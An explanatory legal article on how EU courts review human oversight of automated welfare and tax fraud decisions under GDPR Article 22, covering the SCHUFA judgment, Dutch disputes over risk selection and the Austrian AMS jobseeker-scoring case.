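# Human oversight of automated welfare and tax fraud decisions: how courts in the European Union review it

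## How benefit and tax decisions are automated, and which law a court applies

Welfare and tax authorities across the European Union use software to calculate benefits and taxes, pick out files that may contain fraud or error, and issue payment demands. Human oversight means that officials check what the software produces and depart from it when it is wrong. Under EU law, whether a decision is lawful often depends on this oversight. So when someone challenges a stopped benefit or a tax demand, the court may have to find out what an official did, at which stage, and whether it made any difference.

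### From the claim to the demand for repayment

When someone applies for unemployment benefit, the authority first gathers facts about them, largely by data matching, which means comparing records about one person across separate databases. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes one such system, drawing on a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The software takes salary and work history from the population register and the tax authorities' databases. If the claimant meets every condition, it calculates how much benefit they will receive and for how long, without anyone having to open the file.

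The authority then uses rules or scores to choose which files an official will examine, a step called risk selection. A file may be chosen because the claimant's declared rent does not fit her address, or because a model gives her claim a high risk score, a number or category that expresses the estimated chance of error or fraud. The official examines the file, may ask for bank statements, and then pays, reduces, refuses or stops the benefit. If the authority later concludes that it paid too much, it demands the money back, sometimes with a penalty. Errors at this stage can ruin people, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families for repayment.

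Tax returns are processed in a similar way. If a man who sells used cars declares a modest income, the authority can compare his return with data from employers, banks and private websites. Mikiver and Siitam (2024), in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*, discuss a Latvian case in which the tax authority ordered an online advertising business to supply data on customers who wanted to sell cars. Sellers had to give the site a name, a telephone number, the chassis number and the price, according to Barbey (2022), in *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales*. If the comparison shows nothing unusual, software may issue a tax assessment based on the return as filed. Otherwise, the return goes to an auditor, who accepts or corrects it and may add a fine. Cases of suspected evasion can also go to criminal investigators.

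Software replaces the official when it calculates a result and issues it without human review. In other cases, it influences the official's decision by selecting files, displaying warnings or proposing an outcome. In *EU administrative decision-making delegated to machines*, Hubková (2024) writes about the EU's own administration, where a tool usually supplies one input to a human decision or produces a default decision that an official can correct or annul. She calls full automation rare and gives the example of speeding tickets generated from roadside cameras. Routine benefit calculation is probably another example. Influencing officials can matter as much as replacing them, because an official who sees only the files that software has selected and flagged does not start from a neutral position.

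### Fixed rules and statistical scores

The unemployment benefit system runs on fixed if-then rules that a programmer writes from the statute, such as "if income is below this threshold, then the person qualifies." The same facts always give the same answer. Such systems make errors when the data are wrong or when the programmer has misread the law, and a misreading affects every case in which the rule is applied.

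Statistical scoring is based on past cases. In machine learning, as Hubková explains, developers give the system examples, such as earlier decisions, and the system derives rules from the correlations it finds. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU described scoring as assigning a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicting that the person will behave as the group has. Biber gives the public-sector example of a tool that scores the risk of repeated gender-based violence. The police evaluate that score in light of how serious the threats are. Such scoring is a form of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A score that is accurate about the group can still be wrong about an individual, and a score that wrongly marks someone as suspect is called a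 false positive.

A judge can compare a fixed rule with the statute it is supposed to carry out. But no statute sets the right score for a given claimant, so a court reviewing a score has to look at the data, the error rate and how the official used the score.

A system that applies fixed rules can still be opaque. The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg used a rule-based system to automate various social assistance decisions, and Biber reports that neither its officials nor the company that built the system gave satisfactory answers about how it worked. A journalist had to go to court to establish that the source code was a public document. Disclosure can remedy this kind of secrecy, but it may help much less with a machine-learning model whose developers cannot fully trace how it reached a result.

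### Article 22 of the GDPR

The main EU statute here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It applies to public bodies as well as companies, and the Latvian case confirmed that a national tax authority is subject to it.

Article 22(1) protects people against any decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit or raising a tax bill has legal effects, so the litigation is mostly about the words "decision" and "solely". Although the article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, it operates as a ban, and the person affected does not have to object first. According to DataGuidance's summary of the SCHUFA judgment, SCHUFA's scoring was "prohibited in principle"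 where banks gave it a determining role.

Article 22(2) lifts the ban in three situations:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, meaning the body that determines why and how it uses the data.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Welfare and tax authorities nearly always need a law that authorises an automated decision, because a benefit claim is not a contract and someone who needs the money to pay rent can hardly consent freely. Article 22(3) guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but its wording covers only decisions based on contract or consent. An authorising law has to provide its own safeguards. Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may be based on sensitive data, such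 as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards.

Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. The recital does not itself authorise them, so a court must still find a law that does. The recital also lists an explanation of the decision as a safeguard, but Article 22 does not.

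Critics doubt that so much protection can depend on the word "solely". Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, argues that the protection disappears as soon as an authority employs someone to approve the output formally without any real assessment. She would be right if courts accepted any human involvement as enough. This is why meaningful human intervention matters, which is involvement by someone with the knowledge, authority and time to judge the case and depart from the system's output. Hubková reports a different doubt, raised by the legal scholar Maja Brkan, that perhaps no decision is ever fully automated, because people choose the data, build the tool and interpret the result. Taken literally, this would leave Article 22 with nothing to prohibit. But a programmer who wrote a rule two years ago has not considered the individual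 claim to which it is now applied. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, treats processing as automated when it takes place without human intervention.

If an official played a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR does. The data must still be accurate and relevant, and the authority needs a legal basis for using them. In the Latvian case, the Court held that a tax authority's data requests must be necessary for their specific purpose and must not cover a longer period than that purpose strictly requires (Wahl 2022, *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*). Tax legislation cannot depart from these principles unless the legislature uses the GDPR's procedure for exemptions, according to the law firm Horten (*EU judgment tax authorities must comply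 with GDPR in connection with controls*).

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, which AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reads as a move away from the general ban. A draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that final negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament settled its own position. Until the institutions agree, courts apply the 2016 text. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds oversight duties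 for some systems.

### When the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead

Criminal investigations fall under a separate law, Directive 2016/680, usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. In C-180/21, a Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice of the EU explained that the directive applies only when a competent authority processes personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out criminal penalties. The GDPR covers a benefits office that checks entitlement and a tax inspector who assesses the tax due, even if the inspector comes across fraud. The directive applies once the file reaches investigators with criminal powers.

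Article 11 of the directive separately bans solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect a person. Only a law authorising such decisions can lift the ban, and that law must provide at least a right to human intervention. Administrative fines are harder to classify because the directive's preamble treats "criminal offence" as a concept of EU law. Calling a heavy penalty "administrative" in national law therefore does not settle which regime applies.

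### The Charter and the Convention

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same rank as the EU treaties, above other EU legislation such as the GDPR. It binds member states only when they implement EU law. Processing personal data under the GDPR normally counts as implementing EU law, and so does collecting VAT, but setting the level of a purely national benefit may not.

Article 7 of the Charter protects private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data. Authorities must process such data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate basis in law, and people may see and correct the data an authority holds on them. According to Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, data protection has its own article because it is about fair use and due process,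 even where nothing intimate is at stake. Under Article 47, anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated by an authority is entitled to an effective remedy and a fair hearing before an independent tribunal.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to good administration, is the article litigants most easily misapply, because it binds the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. The Court of Justice confirmed in *YS and Others* (2014) that it does not bind member states. The article includes the right to be heard before an adverse decision, access to one's file, and the authority's duty to give reasons, meaning the facts and legal grounds of its decision. A claimant who sues a municipality must rely on another source of law for these rights. When national authorities apply EU law, general principles developed in the Court's case law impose comparable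 obligations on them. In *Ispas* (2017), a Romanian VAT dispute, the Court relied on such a principle to hold that taxpayers must in general have access, on request, to the documents the authority considered. Where EU law does not apply, national administrative law usually contains similar duties.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with these rights only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim. The Convention also binds states in purely national matters, so it is useful where the Charter does not apply.

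### Which court, and what it examines

Which court hears these disputes depends on the country and the type of challenge. Germany sends most benefit cases to social courts and tax cases to finance courts, while other countries use general administrative courts for many of these cases. Often the person must first lodge an objection with the authority that made the decision, and an official reconsiders it before the case can go to court. A challenge to an entire system may go to a civil court, as happened in The Hague in 2020.

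In judicial review, a court checks whether a decision was lawful. It examines whether the authority had the power to act, followed the right procedure, got the facts right, gave adequate reasons and kept the measure proportionate. The court can annul the decision, and in many tax and benefit cases it can also fix the correct amount. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) describes an Italian dispute over a program that assigned teachers to schools and sent some highly ranked ones far from home. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, did not object in principle to the use of algorithms, but it annulled the assignments because the authority had not published the criteria and had provided no meaningful human supervision.

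A person can also complain to the data protection authority and, if it refuses to act, challenge the refusal in court. National courts must be able to review the authority's binding decisions in full, as SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* notes. The claimant in *OQ v Land Hessen* complained to the authority in Hesse in October 2018, lost in June 2020, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

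That court was unsure whether producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision, so in October 2021 it made a preliminary reference, a question on EU law that a national court sends to the Court of Justice. The parties can suggest a reference but cannot make one. A court whose judgments cannot be appealed must refer an open question of EU law, while lower courts may choose whether to do so. The national court pauses its case when it refers a question, and the parties, the Commission and any member state's government may then submit arguments. In this case the German, Danish, Portuguese and Finnish governments did. The mechanism exists because, as Schröder points out in *The GDPR does not prevent effective administration (but requires appropriate legal bases)*, only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively, so regulators' guidance can be useful but does not settle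 what the law means.

The Court of Justice answered in December 2023, more than five years after the complaint. It interprets the law and leaves national courts to apply it to the facts. The Wiesbaden court therefore still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception to the ban, just as the Latvian court still had to check whether the tax authority had asked for too much data.

A court that reviews an automated benefit or tax decision meets its questions in roughly this order:

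1. Which step in the chain was the decision?
2. Was the official's involvement real, given how officials tend to behave when a system advises them?
3. If no official really decided, did a law allow that, and with which safeguards?
4. If the authority acted on an automated match, what human check does the Court of Justice require?
5. If the challenge is to a whole fraud detection system, or to the way a tax authority selects returns for audit, is the system itself lawful?
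6. Which reasons and records show what the official did?
7. Did the AI Act impose further oversight duties?
8. If oversight was missing, what should the court order?

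## Finding the step that counts as the decision

A benefit claim goes through several steps, and Article 22 applies only to a step that is a "decision". A court therefore has to identify the decision before it can ask whether a human was involved in making it. Suppose a model gives a claim a high risk score, and an official then opens the file and stops the benefit. If stopping the benefit was the decision, it falls outside Article 22 as long as the official really judged the case. If the score was already the decision, no human took part in it, and the official's later review cannot change that, however careful it was.

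The authority will usually argue that the decision is the last step, where its officials are involved, while the claimant will argue that it is an earlier one. The leading judgment on this question concerns a private loan.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A public authority whose data unit scores claims and whose caseworkers decide them can make a similar argument.

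In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU treated Article 22(1) as setting three separate conditions that must all be met: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone even if they have no legal effect, and recital 71 adds that a decision "may include a measure". A calculated probability that someone will repay a loan therefore counted as a decision. The Court dealt with the second condition briefly, finding that SCHUFA produced the score automatically and that this was profiling. It did not ask at that point what a bank employee later did with the score.

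The Court considered the bank's behaviour under the third condition. The German court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and the Court said that the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Because the score played a determining role in the outcome, producing it was itself a decision that significantly affected OQ.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that much depends on that factual finding. Anyone who wants to use SCHUFA against an authority needs evidence of what officials do once they have the score. The Court set no percentage, but if officials stop the benefit in 95 of every 100 flagged cases, the comparison with the bank is close, although the authority may reply that its flags are simply accurate. If they stop it in 20, the score has influenced which cases they look at but has had rather little effect on what they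 decide.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory act, Article 22 could apply at most to the bank's refusal. OQ could not then demand from SCHUFA the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR guarantees for automated decisions, because SCHUFA would not have taken one. The bank would owe her the information but generally would not have it, so dividing the work between two companies could leave her without an explanation of the score.

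The Court returned to Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The dispute was about what information she could demand. It also involved one company scoring for another, so it does not answer the question that most benefit and tax cases raise.

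### When one authority both scores and decides

When a benefits office runs its own model and also takes the final decision, the claimant can ask a single body for an explanation. That removes most of the Court's concern about a gap in legal protection, which the Court tied to situations with three parties. It is therefore unclear whether the "draws strongly" test still applies.

In *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), Pels Rijcken, the law firm that advises the Dutch State, describes two positions a court could take. The court could apply the test only where one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision. A score produced inside a benefits office would then not count as a decision merely because officials tend to follow it. Alternatively, the court could read SCHUFA to mean that "solely" includes "mainly", whoever produces the score. A decision based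 mainly on a score would then fall under Article 22 even if an official signed it.

The Court discussed the bank's reliance on the score when it considered the score's effects, so the judgment gives only weak support for reading "solely" as "mainly". But if the test applied only between organisations, an authority could avoid it by bringing its scoring in-house, with no benefit to the claimant. The broad meaning of "decision" also does not depend on the number of parties. A national court would probably be safer accepting that an in-house score can be a decision and then examining closely what followed from it.

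An official who follows the score in almost every case may not be exercising any judgment. If so, the final decision is itself solely automated, and it may matter less whether the score or the final decision counts as the decision. The main difficulty is with the earlier steps, especially the choice of whom to investigate.

### The Dutch dispute over risk selection

The Dutch tax administration and the Benefits Service, which pays allowances for costs such as rent and childcare, use software to choose which returns and applications an official will check and to settle the rest automatically. One rule selects people who deduct mortgage interest for the first time, because they often make mistakes. SCHUFA raised the question of whether this selection was itself a decision under Article 22. Dutch law has a general exception to that article's ban for automated decisions by public authorities,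 but it does not cover decisions based on profiling. If selection fell under the ban, ordinary risk selection across the Dutch government would be unlawful until parliament passed specific legislation.

On 12 March 2024 Pels Rijcken advised that selecting someone for a check probably counts as a decision. The firm treated selection as a separate step, which software takes without any human, so it did not need to choose between the two interpretations of SCHUFA. It still had to consider how selection affects the person. Selection does not itself change anyone's rights, but someone who is selected may have a legal duty to answer questions, may wait longer for a decision, and may face another check the following year. An official who examines the file is also more likely to find something wrong with it. The firm expected a court to take these possible consequences into account.

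Pels Rijcken also set out two arguments against its own view, that an authority may check anyone and that a check does not change a person's legal entitlements. It thought the second technically sound, but answered that a checked file is in practice more likely to end in a correction. It also warned that "significantly" is an open standard and that it knew of no precedent.

The Dutch data protection authority started from almost the same place and came out on the other side. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), dated 10 October, accepts that selection is a decision based on profiling. In the regulator's view, though, a human can still step in between that decision and its effects. Software may flag a claimant if an official then judges whether anything should happen to her. An authority needs no specific legislation for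 this if it meets five conditions:

- It has examined the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- Being selected has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
- Selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
- The person can find out about the selection.

Pels Rijcken and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also disagreed about people whom the software does not select. Pels Rijcken thought that selection probably had legal effects, because an unselected return leads straight to an automatic tax assessment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treated selection and assessment as separate steps, and reasoned that the assessment has legal effects but is based on the figures in the return, not on the profile. This analysis seems better, because a taxpayer whose return the software accepts as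 filed owes the same amount whatever her profile.

The regulator's emphasis on timing suits the purpose of Article 22, which *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*, a speech on the Court's case law, describes as protecting people from decisions made without a human who can verify that they are correct and fair. Verification is most useful before harm occurs. However, a bank employee was also involved between OQ's score and the refusal of her loan, and SCHUFA's scoring still fell under Article 22. The regulator's approach therefore depends on what "meaningful" means.

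In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, Çapkurt (2025) objects that three of the regulator's five conditions, the two on discrimination and the one on informing people, are worthwhile duties but have no bearing on whether Article 22 applies. Her more serious objection is to the requirement that the official know how the selection rule works. She argues that, after SCHUFA, Article 22 applies based on how strongly the score influences what the official does, regardless of what the official knows. She is right that knowledge and influence are separate, because an official may understand a model perfectly and still follow it every time.

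Çapkurt applies her test to two systems. Amsterdam's Slimme Check ("smart check"), a 2023 pilot, scored 1,582 applications for social assistance and marked 408 for investigation. Officials worked through a six-question checklist before passing any of these on, so she thinks the score probably did not determine what they did.

The other system is the risk model that the Benefits Service used until 2020. Officials knew that an application had scored high but not why, and some looked extra carefully for evidence to confirm the score. The Service also proposed 561 addresses for joint inspection projects with other bodies, 56 of them solely because of the score. The consultants who investigated could not reconstruct how the scores had affected individual people, so nobody can now say whether the Service breached Article 22.

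Her test is harder to apply than the regulator's because it requires evidence of influence, and if anyone has that evidence, it is the authority. Under the regulator's test, a court can often begin by comparing dates.

A member of parliament put her criticism to the government. In its reply of 1 July 2025, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2025), the government accepted that a preparatory step can sometimes be a decision. It saw no conflict between SCHUFA and the regulator's advice. In its view, an authority stays outside Article 22 if it uses selection only to judge whether to ask questions or gather information, and if consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. As far as the government knew, authorities used selection only in this way. It agreed that this is practically impossible to tell without clear documentation, but declined to publish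 a list of all profiling algorithms.

Little evidence supports the government's belief that the ban does not apply in practice. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, held group interviews with eleven public bodies and formed the same impression. But they did not examine the tools in operation, and some of the bodies were still working out which tools they had. The researchers could not rule out that older tools selected the same people more often than others.

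The government has adopted the regulator's position, so a Dutch claimant can expect to face that position in court. Neither piece of advice binds a judge, and under both, the outcome depends largely on what counts as a significant effect.

### When selection alone affects someone significantly

Both pieces of advice rely on guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of the EU's data protection regulators. Under these guidelines, an effect is significant if it is serious enough to deserve attention, for instance because it lasts a long time or may considerably change someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices. Processing that has little effect on most people can still significantly affect someone who is financially vulnerable, as many benefit claimants are.

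Dutch courts have not set a very high threshold for finding that a score or rating significantly affects a person. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a "fraud probability score" that the taxi platform Ola kept on its drivers. Ola objected that the score was for internal use, and the drivers who sued had been placed in the "not suspicious" group. According to Pels Rijcken, the court still found a significant effect because further measures against a driver depended on the score and a bad score implied a serious accusation. In a case against Uber on the same day, the court reached the same result for average passenger ratings, since a low average could indirectly lead to drivers losing their accounts.

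The case closest to welfare is the 2020 judgment of the District Court of The Hague on SyRI, a government system that combined data to detect fraud. The authorities could store a risk report for two years, use it for up to twenty months and give it to police and prosecutors on request. The court held that such a report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it did not always lead to an investigation and could not be the only ground for a sanction. Pels Rijcken notes, however, that the judgment does not make clear whether this finding concerns Article 22 or the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention, so an authority can fairly question whether it applies to Article 22.

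The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the most detailed guidance:

| What follows from the flag without a human judgment | The regulator's view |
|---|---|
| A request for more information | Normally not significant |
| A full check of one tax return | Not significant |
| A later tax assessment | Not significant |
| A higher chance that an official finds an error | Not significant in itself |
| An unannounced home visit | Too drastic to count as a regular check |
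| Full checks year after year | Can be significant |
| A stored flag that keeps working against the person | Soon significant |
| A flag shared with other authorities | Soon significant |

Çapkurt disputes the view that a higher chance of discovery is insignificant. She accepts that every claimant must expect checks, but argues that an algorithm alone should not determine whether an office investigates someone. If it does, she thinks the decision to investigate is probably itself solely automated.

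One request for bank statements is a small burden, but repeated requests are a large one. If one year's flag is a reason to flag the same person the next year, she faces check after check and a lasting extra risk of correction, although no official ever decided that she deserved it. A claimant who suspects this should ask for her selection history over several years, not only the latest flag.

The table oversimplifies delayed payment. The regulator was writing about tax assessments, which a taxpayer can often wait a few weeks for without much harm, unlike someone who needs her benefit to pay the rent. The Working Party treats the refusal of a statutory benefit, such as child or housing benefit, as a legal effect. Suspending a benefit that the claimant already receives is similar enough that a court will probably treat it as a legal effect too, and then the court need not decide whether it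 affects her significantly. Slow handling of a new application is harder to challenge because the applicant's rights have not yet changed. She would have to show how long she waited and what else she had to live on.

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the test is whether this kind of decision can significantly affect people, even if it did little harm in the case at hand. An authority therefore gains little by showing that the claimant had savings to fall back on.

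### A flag, a suspended payment and a late official

Suppose a woman receives social assistance. On 3 March a model flags her file because several people are registered at her address, and the software suspends her payments the same night. On 24 March an official opens the file, sees that she rents a room in a shared house, and restores the payments with arrears.

Under Pels Rijcken's approach, the flag is probably a decision, because software produced it alone and it could lead to serious consequences. Under the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's approach, the flag would have been acceptable but the suspension is not, because it took effect three weeks before a human looked at the case. Both approaches therefore bring the case under Article 22, and the authority that suspended the payments must show that a law allowed it to do so automatically. The official's review on 24 March does not remove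 that requirement, because it came after the woman had gone three weeks without money, though it may count as a safeguard if such a law exists. Limiting SCHUFA to cases with three parties would not help the authority either. Its own software cut off the payments, so the claimant does not need the "draws strongly" test.

Now suppose that the payments continue after the flag. The official opens the file on 24 March, asks for the tenancy agreement, and suspends the benefit on 14 April because the woman has not replied. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would place this outside Article 22, provided that the official understood why the software had selected her and checked whether that reason held in her case, and that the flag had no other significant effects in the meantime. On Pels Rijcken's view, the flag probably remains a decision, since it exposed her to questions and to a greater risk of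 losing her benefit. The benefits authority would then need a law authorising the flag, however well the official handled the case. On Çapkurt's view, the decision to investigate is probably automated if the official opened the file solely because of the flag, even though the suspension was based on a missing document.

Lawyers on either side should therefore establish early when the software flagged the person, when the first consequence took effect, and when an official first opened the file. If the consequence took effect before an official opened the file, the claimant has a strong case under Article 22 and does not need evidence about how officials think.

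The dates are much less conclusive if an official suspended the payments on 3 March with a single click, a minute after the flag appeared. In that case a human acted between the flag and its effect, and the court has to find out whether the official exercised any judgment.

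## Testing whether the official's involvement was real

The GDPR does not specify how much an official has to do for her involvement to count as real. Courts and regulators usually start from guidelines (WP251) that the Article 29 Working Party issued in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. This formal approval without real assessment is called rubber-stamping.

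Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, endorsed the guidelines. They do not bind judges, but an authority that ignores them will have to explain why.

Two later documents give more detail: the Dutch regulator's 2024 advice on risk selection, and *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions. The EDPS paper does not interpret the law, so a claimant can use it to explain how oversight fails, but not as a rule that the authority broke.

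### Six factors and the evidence for each

The first factor is the official's knowledge of the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens requires her to know how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it affects the final decision. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the system was right to select this person. She does not need to read source code, but a "high risk" label alone is not enough for her to know what to check. She would know what to check if she knew, for example, that the model flagged a claimant because several people have registered at the claimant's address, and that it cannot distinguish a shared house from a concealed partner. But having this knowledge does not prove that she used it, as Çapkurt's objection shows.

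The Working Party's phrase "all the relevant data" implies that the official also needs access to the file beyond the score. An official who sees only the data that went into the score can check the calculation but cannot notice what the system left out. In a benefit case, that may be a tenancy agreement or hospital letter that explains the apparent fraud.

Officials need both the formal authority to depart from the output and the practical ability to use it. Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to change the category. According to the EDPS, they were overworked and poorly trained and had no clear guidelines on when to use that power. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Officials may also hesitate to overrule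 a warning because they will have to answer for that decision if the warning later proves correct. The software must also let them intervene.

How much time an official needs depends on the question. In the EDPS's example, judging whether a photograph shows an offence takes longer than checking that it shows a person driving. Similarly, an official can quickly confirm that a claimant has died, but not that two people in one house share their finances. None of these documents sets a minimum number of minutes, but caseloads indicate how much time officials have. An official who closes 120 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day has less than four minutes for each. Targets can also discourage proper review. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by matching income data, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, partly because management measured how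 many they issued.

A duty to record reasons forces the official to form a view and leaves something for a court to read. The Working Party wanted organisations to use their data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. That record describes the process rather than the individual case. Authorities often require reasons only when an official departs from the output. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, and may leave no recorded reasoning in the cases where the official agreed, which are the ones a court most needs to understand.

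The override rate is the share of cases in which officials depart from the system's output. In a consultation draft of March 2025, the Dutch regulator called monitoring this rate a simple method and a possible "starting point for further investigation", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The regulator also suggested giving assessors deliberately misleading outputs to see whether they notice. This test is more informative than the rate alone, because a low rate can mean either that officials approve everything or that the system is usually right.

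| Factor | Evidence of a real judgment | Evidence of rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The official can explain why the system flagged this file and which errors it tends to make | The official saw a bare score or had no training on the system |
| Access to the file | The decision deals with facts that the system did not use | The official opened only the screen that showed the score |
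| Authority | Officials change outcomes without asking permission | Managers discourage departures or must approve each one |
| Time | Time stamps and caseloads leave room to read the file | The official spent seconds on a disputed question, or worked to targets that count only closed files |
| Recorded reasons | The official wrote reasons about this person before the decision took effect | The same text appears in many decisions, or the reasons date from after the objection |
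| Override rate | Officials depart from the output about as often as independent checks find it wrong | Officials almost never depart, although checks or objections reveal many errors |

A court should not simply add these factors up, because an official who lacked the knowledge, the file, the authority or the time could not have judged the case, however strong the other factors were. The EDPS similarly adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues and considers all of them necessary, including access to the relevant information and the ability to override the system. Recorded reasons and the override rate, by contrast, are evidence of what the official did. An official may have thought hard about a case and written nothing down, though her employer will then struggle to prove it.

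### The Austrian jobseeker case

In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) reviewed a scoring system that had already been in litigation for three years. The public employment service (AMS) had been developing it since 2016. The system estimated how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period, and placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. It used data such as age group, gender, nationality group, education, health, care duties and previous career, but not data on motivation, addiction, debt or housing. Advisers were to use the result as a starting point for a conversation with the jobseeker, and then choose the group and the support themselves.

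People in the low-prospects group could get 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the processing from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. Its main reasons were that no statute specifically authorised the profiling, and Article 22. The authority conceded that internal guidelines gave the adviser the last word, but it argued that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could review compliance with them. It also thought that some advisers might rely on the score alone, particularly since the AMS had shortened consultation times.

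The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. It found that the guidelines did bind everyone in the organisation. They required the adviser to discuss the calculated prospects with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide. The AMS had also issued working instructions and trained its staff not to accept the result without question. Because the rules were so clear, the court saw no reason to assume that the decisions were fully automated.

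The court set aside the worry that advisers would routinely adopt the score, because it saw the case as covering whether the processing was lawful, not whether the AMS prevented staff from misusing it. This is the weakest part of the judgment. Article 22 depends on what a decision was based on, and if advisers always adopt the score, their decisions are based on it, whatever the manual requires. The court did have a good excuse, since compulsory use had not begun and it was largely judging a plan.

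The regulator appealed, and on 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the 2020 judgment aside. It found that the statute described the AMS's task and the data it could use clearly enough to give the processing a legal basis, and that the legislature did not have to name the scoring itself. But it treated the ban on automated decisions as a separate legal question. The Court of Justice had decided SCHUFA two weeks earlier, and PPC Land attributes the outcome to that precedent.

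Accounts differ on how far the ruling went. According to IOE's *Austria*, a news item from the International Organisation of Employers, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof confirmed that the scoring was automated decision-making under Article 22. If it had held this without qualification, the Federal Administrative Court could hardly have reached the opposite result later, because Austrian courts must follow its legal view when a case returns to them. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof more likely held that the scoring would fall under Article 22 if it largely determined what the advisers did, and that the lower court had to establish whether it did.

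On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time after a much closer look at the advisers' role. PPC Land reports findings that match most of the six factors:

- Training taught advisers to look for what the algorithm missed, such as debt, housing problems and detailed qualifications.
- They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check its plausibility.
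- They always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing the person's prospects.
- They were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value where their own assessment differed, and the software could not overwrite a correction.
- The AMS monitored corrections so that it could step in if advisers routinely accepted the scores.

The regulator had relied on expert reports about automation bias, the tendency to give a system's output more weight than it deserves. The court found no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

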